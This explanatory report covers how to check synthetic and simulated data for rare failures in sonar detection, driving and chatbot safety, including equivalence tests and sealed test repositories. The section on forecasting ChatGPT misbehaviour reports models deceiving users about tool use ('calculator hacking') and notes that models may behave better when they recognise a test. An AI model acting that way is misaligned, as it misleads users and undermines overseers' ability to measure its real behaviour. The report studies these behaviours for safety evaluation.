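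Generating more examples does not create more information about the real event. Suppose a team has ten real sonar images of mines, three of which show partly buried mines. It fits a generator to them and makes 10,000 images, about 3,000 of which show partly buried mines. If the team treated these as 10,000 independent observations, it would conclude with 95 percent confidence that between 29 and 31 percent of mines are partly buried. But the ten real images are consistent with anything from 7 to 65 percent, and generating more images does not narrow that range.

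The ten images may also leave out whole categories of mine. If one mine in ten is wedge-shaped, a random sample of ten will contain no wedges 35 percent of the time, and a generator fitted only to that sample has no basis for producing one. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which says that processing data cannot add information about the population the data came from.

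A generator can add information beyond the ten cases if it draws on another source. It can learn what sand and gravel look like from earlier training on thousands of sonar images. Physical rules can put the acoustic shadow in the right place, and an engineer can supply a mine's wedge shape from a drawing. The generator might then produce images of that mine on 20 kinds of seabed, which could help a detector considerably.

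However, each addition is an assumption that could be wrong, and none of them shows how often mines are buried. The team should record whether each property of the synthetic examples came from the real cases, earlier training, physics or a guess. It should also set aside its real test cases before fitting the generator. Otherwise the generator may reproduce those cases in the training data, which causes the same leakage as making altered copies before splitting the data.

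### Steering a generator towards danger

Some newer generators produce entire traffic scenes. A driving world model predicts how a scene will develop, often as video, and how it would change if the car acted differently. GAIA-2, for example, can generate matching views from several cameras. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys these models and related ways of making rare scenes.

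Some methods edit real recordings. SynDiff-AD can turn a sunny scene into a rainy night while keeping its layout, so the original labels should still apply. LiDAR-EDIT moves vehicles around in a laser scan and fills in the background they had hidden. Editing keeps much of the real scene, but it can make labels wrong, for example when generated rain completely hides a cyclist who is still labelled.

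World models that generate a scene from start to finish also accumulate small errors, because each moment builds on the one before. According to Zeng and Dong, objects may vanish, views from different cameras may disagree, and vehicles may move in impossible ways. This is a particular problem for rare events, because a crash at the end of a long sequence may be the least reliable part of the video, and it is the part the team most wants to see.

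Dangerous scenes are as rare in a world model's output as in its training data, so researchers steer the generator towards them. In a diffusion model, they can do this by adding a push towards greater danger at each step of noise removal. If p(x) is the probability that the ordinary model would generate scene x, d(x) is a danger score and s is the strength of the push, the steered model generates x with a probability roughly proportional to

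p(x) × e^(s × d(x))

In an invented example, the ordinary model generates two kinds of dangerous scene. A car cuts in closely in one scene in 1,000, and this has a danger score of 5. A car passes through a solid barrier in one scene in a billion, because the model has learned physics imperfectly, and this has a score of 10. At a strength of 1, the steered model produces the realistic scene about 6,700 times as often as the impossible one, but at a strength of 4 it produces the impossible scene about 485 times as often as the realistic one.

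If the danger score measures only how close two cars get, the highest-scoring scene may be an impossible one in which both cars occupy the same space. Zeng and Dong warn that steering the generator can optimise a poor proxy for danger, so better results on synthetic scenes may not reduce real risk. The generator may also produce only a few kinds of crash.

Zeng and Dong propose filtering the generated scenes and checking how they affect a complete driving system. A filter for physical feasibility would reject a scene in which a car speeds up from 10 to 25 metres per second in one second, because ordinary tyres don't have enough grip for that. Another would check that a cyclist who leaves one camera's view appears in the next. Others would look for wrong labels, sensor readings that break the laws of physics, and violations of traffic rules. They also recommend building safety constraints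 into the generator, estimating its uncertainty and running its scenes through a simulator.

Even a good filter can leave many impossible scenes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 steered scenes are impossible, and a filter removes 95 percent of those but also 20 percent of the realistic ones. It would keep 45 impossible scenes and 80 realistic ones, so 36 percent of the remaining scenes would be impossible. Weaker steering would probably help more than a slightly better filter, because it would produce fewer impossible scenes.

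Scenes that pass every filter may still do little to make a car safer. Zeng and Dong cite research in which driving models predicted recorded journeys about equally well but completed anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of their drives in a simulator. Tests on recordings return the car to the correct position at every step, so a mistake doesn't affect what happens next as it does in a simulator. A team should therefore judge synthetic training scenes by whether the finished system crashes less. Zeng and Dong say the field still lacks standard ways to measure this, how realistic the scenes are, and how many kinds of rare event they cover.

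The filter for traffic rules should require realistic roads and signals but let other drivers behave recklessly in ways that real people do, because real cars meet such drivers. The team can check its filters by running them on recordings of real near misses. A filter that rejects any of these is too strict.

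## Check simulated and synthetic data against reality

Synthetic scenes can pass every filter and still differ from reality in ways that affect a detector, so a team has to compare them with real data. Thales and Faculty did this for the seabed detector. Besides their real images, they had 1,268 synthetic targets and 1,248 synthetic images of clutter. These were rendered from three-dimensional models in Blender, a graphics program, and then restyled by a generative adversarial network to resemble acoustic images.

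Networks of this kind are known to have faults: they can repeat a patch of texture like tiles, make edges too sharp, or get the broad pattern right and the fine detail wrong. The team looked for these faults with two measurements. The first was the spectral centroid, the average frequency in an image, which rises with fine texture and noise. It was much lower in the synthetic images than in the real ones, for both targets and clutter. The second was the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which compares each pixel with another at a fixed distance and angle. The synthetic images were more uniform on this measure, perhaps because textures repeated or because the images had too little noise or clutter.

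Thales points out that such differences don't make the images useless, since odd-looking examples sometimes help a model to generalise. But the detector's type of neural network is very sensitive to frequency, so it might process the two kinds of image quite differently. To test this, the team trained detectors on six mixes of data and tested each one separately on real and synthetic images.

### Two scores that disagree

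The experiment used two scores. With TP for targets found, FN for targets missed and FP for false alarms, the F2 score is

5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

A miss therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm. The other score, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the detector ranks targets above clutter and doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

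| Training data | F2, synthetic test | F2, real test | Ranking, synthetic test | Ranking, real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mixed, 11 real targets and 1,251 synthetic | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Mixed, 11 real targets and 12 synthetic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mixed, with altered copies of real targets | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| The same, with less synthetic data | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
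| Real only, with altered copies | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In tests on real images, training on real data gave a much higher F2 score than training on synthetic data (0.74 against 0.17), but a lower ranking score (0.52 against 0.72).

The thresholds probably explain much of this. The team set separate thresholds for real and synthetic images, each using validation images of the same kind. But the synthetic-only experiment had no real validation images, so its threshold for real images wasn't based on real data. Suppose a detector gives synthetic targets a probability of about 0.9 and synthetic clutter about 0.1, and the team sets the threshold at 0.5. If real targets get 0.3 and real clutter gets 0.1, the detector ranks every real target above all the real clutter but still misses every target. A few real validation images would have shown that the threshold should be about 0.2.

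The high F2 score for training on real data is also less impressive than it looks. Several of the mixes used 1,231 of the 1,248 real clutter images for training, which left 17 for validation and testing, the same number as the targets, so the real test set was probably about half targets. On a test like that, a detector that called every image a target would get an F2 score of 0.83, and one that ranked images at random would get a ranking score of about 0.5. The detector trained on real data had a lower F2 score than the first and a ranking score hardly better than the second, so it may have learned almost nothing useful about new real images. Thales says it never expected these small models to do well on real data.

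With so few real targets, chance could also explain many of the differences in the table. If nine of the 17 went into the test set and a detector found seven of them, its true recall could be from 40 to 97 percent.

The team also examined how one of the mixed-data detectors represented the images internally. The training images formed four groups, because the detector had learned to separate real images from synthetic ones as well as targets from clutter. On new images, it could still tell synthetic targets from synthetic clutter, but not real targets from real clutter. The synthetic examples were too easy, and the detector had learned a rule that worked only on them.

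Thales proposes judging synthetic data by the difference between the real and synthetic scores, with a difference near zero as the goal. This difference is informative only once the detector works on real images. The detector trained on real data had ranking scores of 0.52 and 0.55, a difference of only 0.03, but random guessing would produce a difference just as small.

Thales, as a defence supplier, and Faculty could both gain from demand for checks on synthetic data. But the result reflects badly on the synthetic images they tested, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to promote a product. In *Synthetic data is not a shortcut*, Collins, Clay and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can claim assurance for a model trained or validated on synthetic data until they have a way to assure the data.

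Thales recommends generating synthetic clutter until it is indistinguishable from real clutter, and only then making the smaller change needed to produce targets. The team could check the simulated seabed, noise and sensor against 1,248 real images, and would need the 28 real targets only to check what a target adds to the image. This approach would help any team with many ordinary cases and few rare ones.

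### Failing to find a difference is not showing similarity

A common way to decide whether synthetic data is close enough to real data is to run a significance test and accept the synthetic data if the test finds no evidence of a difference. This favours teams with little data, because a test on a small sample will usually miss even a large difference.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof the other way round. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it can tolerate, and then has to show that the true difference lies inside it. Suppose a team stops a car on a test track and repeats each stop in a simulator. The real car takes 0.4 metres longer on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2 metres from one stop to the next. The team decided beforehand that it could tolerate an average error of 1 metre. The 90 percent confidence interval for the average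 difference is

0.4 ± t × 2/√n

where n is the number of paired stops and t is about 1.65 when n is large. If the whole interval lies between −1 and 1, the team has shown equivalence with a 5 percent risk of error at each end. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests.

| Paired stops | 90% interval, in metres | Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 to 2.3 | No | No |
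| 50 | −0.1 to 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 500 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

With five stops, the significance test detects no difference between the simulator and reality, even though the simulator could be off by more than 2 metres. With 500 stops, it detects a difference too small to matter for this purpose.

According to *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018), the method comes from biostatistics, and its two possible errors harm different people. Accepting an inaccurate device harms the user, while rejecting an accurate one harms the manufacturer. When the device is a simulator for a safety-critical system, wrongly accepting it may also harm bystanders, so the manufacturer shouldn't choose the margin alone.

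The team also has to compare a property that matters to the system being tested. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports ratings of videos on a five-point scale. Videos from the CARLA driving simulator scored about 1.6 points below real ones. Those from the new method differed from real ones by between −0.18 and 0.16 points, within the half-point margin for equivalence. This is good evidence that the new videos look real to people, but weaker evidence that they are suitable for testing a detector, because, as Thales found, a detector can rely on differences in texture that people may not notice.

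### Equivalence for crash scenarios

*Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to the seconds before a rear-end crash. Engineers simulate such crashes with and without a new safety system to estimate how many it would prevent, so an unrealistic set would make the estimate misleading.

Researchers compared 866 reconstructed German crashes with a reference set of 5,000 crashes, which they generated from American data and reweighted to represent crashes with injuries. They compared the sets on four measurements, including the change in the front car's speed during the crash and the last moment when hard braking could have prevented it. For each measurement, they used Bayesian inference to find the range that contained the difference between the sets with 95 percent probability, and declared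 equivalence only if the whole range fell within the margin.

Only the front car's hardest braking passed the equivalence test. A conventional significance test gave almost the opposite result, finding significant differences in every measurement except the front car's change in speed. A team relying on significance would have rejected the hardest-braking measurement and accepted the change in speed, even though the change in speed had failed the equivalence test.

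This doesn't settle how similar German and American crashes are. Wu (2026) explains in his thesis, *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, that the margins were chosen to show how the two kinds of test can disagree, and that a real safety assessment would need different ones. The reference set was also synthetic, so passing would have shown agreement with the best available model of real crashes rather than with the crashes themselves.

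A single number for the difference between two data sets may not show where they differ. Wu gives the example of two synthetic sets that are equally far from the reference by a standard measure. One has the wrong share of urgent situations, in which the driver brakes with little time left, and the other has the wrong share of situations with plenty of time. The first error is much more serious for testing emergency braking.

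A follow-up by Wu, Sander and colleagues, *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios*, therefore divides the reference cases into equal groups and gives each a weight. To set the weights, engineers simulate the reference crashes with the safety system installed and see, for example, where people would still be injured. In their illustration, each group contains 20 percent of the reference cases:

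| Group | Share of synthetic cases | Relative error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 16% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 18% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 26% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The error in group 1 is a third of the error in group 5 but counts for almost as much after weighting. The paper's case study, on an emergency braking system, allowed a weighted error of up to 0.10 in any group. By that standard, this synthetic set would fail because of groups 1 and 5, and the engineers would know to fix the synthetic crashes in those groups.

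Such a test needs far more real cases than most teams with a rare failure have. In a group with a weight of 1, a limit of 0.10 means the synthetic share must be within two percentage points of the real 20 percent. Even if the two shares matched perfectly, a team would need about 1,500 real cases to measure the real share to within two points. With 28 cases, the margin of error would be about 15 points.

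Testing each measurement separately can also miss unrealistic combinations. Suppose fast drivers in real traffic usually leave long gaps. A generator could produce the right speeds and the right gaps but pair them at random. The speeds and gaps would each pass their own test, but the synthetic traffic would contain too many fast cars close behind others. Wu tests measurements separately because testing them together would require substantially more data and stronger assumptions.

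If a team has almost no real cases, it can at least compare two simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes using two commercial simulators to search for dangerous situations for a pedestrian-warning system, with 400 situations from each. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 57 percent of the situations from one simulator and 59 percent from the other. But the car hit the pedestrian in 99 percent of the first set and 86 percent of the second, so the simulators' agreement depends on what the team measures. Disagreement is a useful warning, but two simulators can agree because they share a mistake.

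### Correct a simulated failure rate with paired tests

A team can use a somewhat inaccurate simulator if it measures and corrects for the error. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which a car has near misses in 17 of 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 of 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 percent). The simulated rate appears 1.15 percentage points too low, but because of chance, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.9 points. The real rate might therefore be slightly below the simulated one or more than twice as high.

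Pairing can make the comparison more precise. The team runs the same situation in reality and in the simulator, for example by driving an encounter on a test track and then rebuilding it from the recording. Let r be 1 if the system fails in reality and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be the same for the simulator. Averaged over all the situations the system will meet,

average of r = average of s + average of (r − s)

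The first term on the right is the simulated failure rate, which the team can estimate from a large number N of cheap simulations. The second is the simulator's error, which it estimates from a small number n of paired tests. The corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ s + (1/n) Σ (r − s)

Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 simulations end in failure. In 100 paired tests, each run both in simulation and in reality, the system fails only in reality three times and only in simulation once. Tests with the same result in both don't affect the correction, so it is (3 − 1)/100, or 2 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is 4 percent.

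The variance of the estimate is the sum of two parts:

0.02 × 0.98/10,000 + (0.04 − 0.02²)/100 ≈ 0.000002 + 0.000396

The square root is about 0.02, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 percentage points. This figure is rough because there are so few disagreements. Nearly all of the margin comes from the paired tests, so a million more simulations would hardly reduce it.

In this example, the simulations do not make the estimate more precise. If the system also failed one test in both reality and simulation, the real tests alone would show four failures in 100. That gives the same 4 percent, with a margin of error that is, if anything, slightly smaller.

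Pairing real tests with simulated ones is more useful when the simulator usually fails in the same cases as the real system. Suppose the real system fails in 40 of 1,000 paired tests, and the simulator reproduces 36 of these failures and adds two false ones. With another 100,000 simulations, the margin of error on the real failure rate would be about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 from the real tests alone. Without the simulator, the team would need about six times as many real tests to get the same precision.

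*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this idea, prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a smaller sample of measured outcomes. The paired cases have to represent the situations the system will meet. If engineers adjust the simulator to match those cases, they need different ones to measure its error, for the same reason that a team keeps its test set out of training.

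The correction can't support a claim about a very rare failure. Suppose a simulator predicts one failure in a million, and 100 paired tests show no disagreement. By the 3/n rule, the system could still fail in up to 3 percent of the situations where the simulator predicts no failure. Showing that such failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million paired tests with no disagreement. Importance sampling can direct more of the paired tests to dangerous situations, but some must still cover situations that look safe. Chou and colleagues similarly recommend that people who use a model to screen ideas for new products test a random sample of the ideas it rejects.

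### Forecasting how ChatGPT will misbehave

Chatbot developers can compare simulation with reality on a much larger scale, because they record millions of conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the last answer and has a new model write another. Another AI model then grades the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The share of bad answers forecasts how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the same grader measures the real rate.

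The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although those forecasts used a method that was changed after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of how often a model would misbehave was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate changed by at least that factor, the method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, could predict only some of these changes. In the forbidden-content categories that both methods could predict, the new method was right about 92 percent of these changes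 and the existing tests about 54 percent.

The researchers had predicted that the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. One reason is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate in eight of 11 categories, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

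The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Anyone who approved the model because this behaviour seemed to have almost disappeared would have been badly wrong.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. Because the model and the users' requests were the same as in reality, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulated environment, such as its imitation of web searches. They estimate that with a perfect environment their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Other teams can run the same check by simulating a system whose real record they already know.

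The environment is harder to imitate when an AI agent edits files and runs programs, and running an untested model on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another AI model imitate the tools, then asked a third model to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The third model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent once the imitator had access to material such as the original code and earlier tool responses. Random guessing would give 50 percent. OpenAI also says that rates of misbehaviour in real and simulated use of GPT-5.4 as a coding agent matched "just about, within error bars". This shows only that the test found no clear difference; to claim equivalence, OpenAI would need to set a margin and show that the difference falls inside it.

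Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for models to recognise, which matters because they may behave better when they recognise one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent for traditional tests.

The same graders produced both the forecast and the result, so the good match between the two numbers doesn't show that the graders are right. If they miss a subtle form of deception, both numbers will be too low and may still match. The conversations also exclude business customers, uploaded files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

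OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but could still happen regularly at ChatGPT's scale. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for these cases, but it would not reveal failures that depend on a new feature nobody has used yet. Outsiders can do a rougher version of the test with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data.

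### What rules ask of a simulator

Rules for simulators require different kinds of evidence. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to support their safety case with simulation if they show that the tools are valid for the situations concerned, including by comparison with physical tests. Under NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, teams grade several aspects of a simulation, such as its validation and the quality of its input data, and report the results to the decision-maker, who can then see, for example, that a simulator has excellent software but poor input data.

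ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, ties the amount of evidence a model needs to the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. By this reasoning, a seabed simulator needs only modest checks if it helps engineers choose which sonar settings to try at sea, but far more if it replaces the sea trials.

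None of these documents sets a single margin that every simulator must meet, so developers and reviewers have to agree on one for each use. The standards are also harder to apply to generated images than to physics models. Engineers can check whether a physics program solves its equations correctly, but a generative network has no equations for sound or light to check, so more of the evidence has to come from comparison with real data.

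### Whether synthetic results should count as safety evidence

Chou and colleagues, from universities and companies including Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, could not agree on whether synthetic evidence can replace live experiments. They say the case for it is strongest when real data is expensive, slow, scarce or risky to collect. Even a large live experiment may be too small to detect a rare failure, and physical tests can also rely on imitation, such as a dummy child on a test track. Safety cases limited to real events would have to leave out many of the most dangerous situations.

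The main objection is that whatever makes real data scarce also makes the simulator hard to check. Chou and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, where simulation is vital for reducing the risk to people but leaving out a rare situation could be catastrophic. They also note that reweighting can correct for tasks that are too common or too rare in a test, but not for tasks missing from it. Thales expects the operational use of synthetic data in defence to remain limited until there is a rigorous and widely accepted way to assure it.

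Simulated failures deserve more weight than simulated successes. When a simulated car gets stuck at a roundabout, engineers can look for the fault in its software or try to reproduce the failure on a track without knowing how realistic the rest of the simulator is. A simulated success is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have failed in the same simulation.

Suppose a team is 90 percent confident that a system is free of a certain dangerous fault, and there is a one in ten chance that its simulator could not reveal the fault. The odds that the system is free of the fault start at 9 to 1. Clean simulations, however many the team runs, can multiply those odds by at most ten, to 90 to 1, or about 98.9 percent confidence.

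To estimate the chance that the simulator would miss a fault, the team can replay known real failures and count how many it reproduces. If it reproduces nine out of ten, the best estimate is 10 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the chance could be as high as 39 percent. If it is 39 percent, a set of simulations that shows no fault would multiply the odds that the system is free of the fault by only about 2.5, raising the team's confidence from about 90 percent to about 96 percent. The team would gain more from finding another 20 real failures to replay than from running another million simulations.

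## Build and use a shared test repository

Since real failures are so scarce, organisations that each hold a few have good reason to share them for testing. A folder of 40 sonar images is only a dataset. It becomes a shared test repository when someone records what each case is for, decides who may use it and keeps the collection in order for years. An invented entry for the seabed detector might look like this:

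| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and version | Target 17, version 3 |
| Origin | Real recording from a navy survey, never used for training |
| Related cases | Targets 18 to 20 show the same mine |
| Expected outcome | Detector reports a mine (two of three experts agreed on the label) |
| Conditions | Gravel seabed, 30 metres away, partly buried |
| Exposure weight | 0.13 |
| Access | Sealed, used in four tests so far |

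The version number is needed because test cases change. If an expert discovers that three objects labelled as mines are boulders, and the labels are corrected, last year's scores are no longer comparable with this year's. The custodian, the organisation that maintains the collection and runs the tests, should keep the old version and rerun earlier detectors on the new one.

A common format prevents mistakes that are harder to notice. Suppose one database of traffic situations records the gap between two cars from bumper to bumper, and another records it from centre to centre. For cars 4.5 metres long, a gap of 6 metres in the first database would be 10.5 metres in the second. A simulator that treated the 10.5 metres as a bumper-to-bumper gap would run a much easier test than the recorded situation.

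The exposure weight corrects for the way people collect cases. Suppose 30 of the 40 mines are partly buried, because the navy was worried about those, but only one in ten mines at sea is partly buried. Each buried mine then gets a weight of 0.10/0.75, or 0.13, and each of the others gets 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. If a detector finds half the buried mines and all the others, its raw recall is 63 percent, but its weighted recall, which estimates how it will do at sea, is 95 percent.

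### Four collections and a toolbox

The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI created Safety Pool, a database of traffic scenarios that a simulator can run. SUNRISE, an EU research project that finished in August 2025, built a platform for searching such databases. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a collaboration of three American professional bodies, began in 2020 as a collection for COVID-19 research. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) presents DR-AIR, a public repository of AI reliability data.

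| Repository | What it holds | Who can use it | What it has achieved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool | More than 250,000 road scenarios | Organisations that enrol, using credits | More than 500 organisations had enrolled by January 2023 |
| SUNRISE | Links to other organisations' scenario databases | Users of its online platform | Partners tried the framework on several use cases |
| MIDRC | Medical images, about 80% open and 20% sealed | Anyone for the open part, nobody outside for the sealed part | A contest between nine algorithms, on other withheld cases |
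| DR-AIR | Records of AI incidents and test results | Anyone | Estimates of how often self-driving cars leave autonomous mode |

The figures for Safety Pool come from the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2023) and measure the database's size, not the number of faults found with it. The magazine reports that many of the scenarios focus on finding failures. Results from any search for failures give a failure rate only if each scenario carries an exposure weight. These weights are easier to get when the scenarios come from continuous recordings of traffic, because testers can count how often each type occurred. *scenario.center* (2024) describes a method for building a database from such recordings.

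SUNRISE left scenarios in their existing databases and provided a framework for searching them. According to the European Commission's research site CORDIS, users can search many different external databases for safety-relevant scenarios and assign each one to a simulator, a test track or a mixture of the two. CORDIS also lists an open-access library of test cases among the project's planned deliverables. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, aims to connect Safety Pool with several other scenario databases, including ADScene and StreetWise. The CCAM Partnership's project description, *SYNERGIES*, lists the lack of interoperable scenario databases among the problems the project has to solve, so a single search across all of them was still an aim.

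DR-AIR contains the results of past tests and incidents. An outsider can use it to repeat a published analysis but mostly can't run a new system on it. The part most useful for estimating rates comes from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when the car leaves autonomous mode and the human driver takes over. The cleaned records cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019 and include each car's monthly mileage. Researchers used the mileage to estimate disengagements per mile and found that the rate was falling for Waymo and Cruise. The fall is only indirect evidence of safety, because human drivers choose when to make many of the disengagements and may have grown more relaxed.

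Another part of DR-AIR describes 72 reliability problems from a public database of AI incidents, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. Zheng and colleagues warn that these records don't show how likely an incident is, because the number of AI systems in use is unknown and some incidents go unreported. Testers can still use them to choose what to test. But before a written report, whether from this database or an incident reporting scheme, can become a test case, someone has to reconstruct the situation and decide what the system should have done.

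The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) provides software rather than test cases. Its open-source tools can, for example, degrade clean images to imitate a poor sensor and measure how much worse a detector performs. Two contractors with different secret images can then use the same measurements, although neither can tell whether the other's images were easier.

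### How MIDRC seals a fifth of its images

By early 2023, MIDRC had sealed about 20,000 of its roughly 152,000 imaging studies, which 40 sites had helped to supply (MIDRC, 2023). New images arrive in batches, and *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the centre divides each batch. If a patient is already in the collection, the centre puts the new images with the old ones, so that no patient appears in both the sealed and unsealed sets. It then groups the remaining patients by hospital, type of image, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly seals about one patient in five within each group.

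To test this, Baughan and colleagues divided the same 5,000 patients 2,000 times by their method and 2,000 times at random. Their method usually balanced the open and sealed parts better, but not for the smallest groups. Sorting patients first made no significant difference for the sample's 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, for example. Sorting by several characteristics at once produces up to 9,072 groups, so a rare patient will often be alone in a group and is then assigned at random.

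A repository for rare failures consists almost entirely of rare cases, so the custodian should work out how many the final test needs, seal those first and release the rest. If the custodian instead sealed each case with a probability of one in five, there would be an 11 percent chance of sealing none of ten examples of a failure. A one-in-five share is also too low. It would put eight of 40 real mines in the sealed test, and a perfect score on eight supports a recall of only 69 percent. Sealing 29 would allow a perfect score to support 90 percent but leave 11 for training.

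### Three tiers for restricted material

A repository with secret or private cases can't give everyone the same access, but it doesn't have to lock everything away either. It can divide its material into three tiers:

| Tier | Contents | Who has access | What an outsider can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Scoring software, file format, synthetic cases, released real cases | Anyone | The whole test |
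| Controlled | Real cases for finding and diagnosing faults | Vetted researchers, in a secure room or on a secure computer | The whole test, but only for those with clearance |
| Sealed | Real cases kept for final tests | The custodian's staff | Nothing directly, though the custodian can rerun the same program for an auditor |

In the open tier, anyone can check that the scoring software counts hits and misses correctly. NPPAD, the public collection of simulated nuclear accidents, would fit in this tier. In the controlled tier, a vetted researcher can look at an image a detector got wrong and question its label. Everyone else has to rely on what that researcher is allowed to publish.

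Developers send their finished program to the sealed tier and get a result back. MIDRC says it tests only finalised algorithms, each for a particular clinical task and patient group. It draws a random sample of sealed cases to suit the task and, according to Baughan and colleagues, returns only a summary of the algorithm's performance, with no results for individual cases. Outsiders have to trust the custodian unless it can prove that it ran the test properly. The next section addresses this problem.

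Comparing a detector's results across the three tiers can also reveal problems with the tiers themselves. If it finds 95 percent of the mines in the open tier but 60 percent in the sealed one, the open cases are probably too easy, or developers have trained on them. The custodian can publish that gap without revealing any sealed images.

Some evidence suggests that developers report higher scores when they choose their own test cases. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology* reviews programs that find dividing cells in tissue images and are scored from 0 to 1. On one collection, three studies that used the organisers' hidden test reported scores of 0.66 to 0.747, while five that held back some of the available images for testing reported 0.68 to 0.94. The studies used different programs and the hidden test may have been harder, so the difference may not be due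 to who chose the test cases.

### How a sealed test wears out

Every score the custodian reports reveals something about the sealed cases, and a developer can use it to raise the next score without improving the detector. Suppose a sealed test has 100 cases, and a developer submits 100 programs that each give fixed but arbitrary answers. By luck, some will get more than half right. The developer reverses the answers of those that got fewer than half and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program will score about 79 percent on the sealed test but would score only 50 percent on new cases.

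The trick raises the score more on smaller tests. The same 100 programs would produce a score of about 93 percent on 28 cases, but only about 53 percent on 10,000. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team does a slower version of it unintentionally when it keeps every change that raises its sealed score and drops every change that lowers it.

When test data is restricted, scores can also reveal what it contains. For example, a contractor who submits a detector that responds only to wedge-shaped objects and gets back "4 of 28 found" learns roughly how many wedge-shaped mines the navy has on file.

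Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a way to limit the damage by counting the information released. If all the answers so far would fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ sets of answers that the developer could have received, and so at most 2ᵏ detectors that a developer with a fixed strategy might submit next. If any one inadequate detector has a probability β of passing by luck, the chance that the next submission is inadequate and passes is at most

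2ᵏ × β

The custodian can use this reasoning to decide what to report. Suppose a detector passes only if it finds all n sealed targets, and the claim is a recall of at least 90 percent. A detector below that level passes with a probability of at most 0.9ⁿ, so for a single attempt 29 targets keep the risk under 5 percent. If the developer may try ten times and hears only "fail" until a version passes, the only possible sequence of answers before each attempt is all fails. The total risk is then at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ, and 51 targets are enough. If the custodian instead reports the exact number found each time, there could be about n⁹ sequences of answers by the tenth attempt, and the same reasoning requires about 570 targets. That is a worst case, and an honest developer would increase the risk far less. But a custodian with 51 targets can guarantee a risk under 5 percent over ten attempts only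 if it withholds the exact counts.

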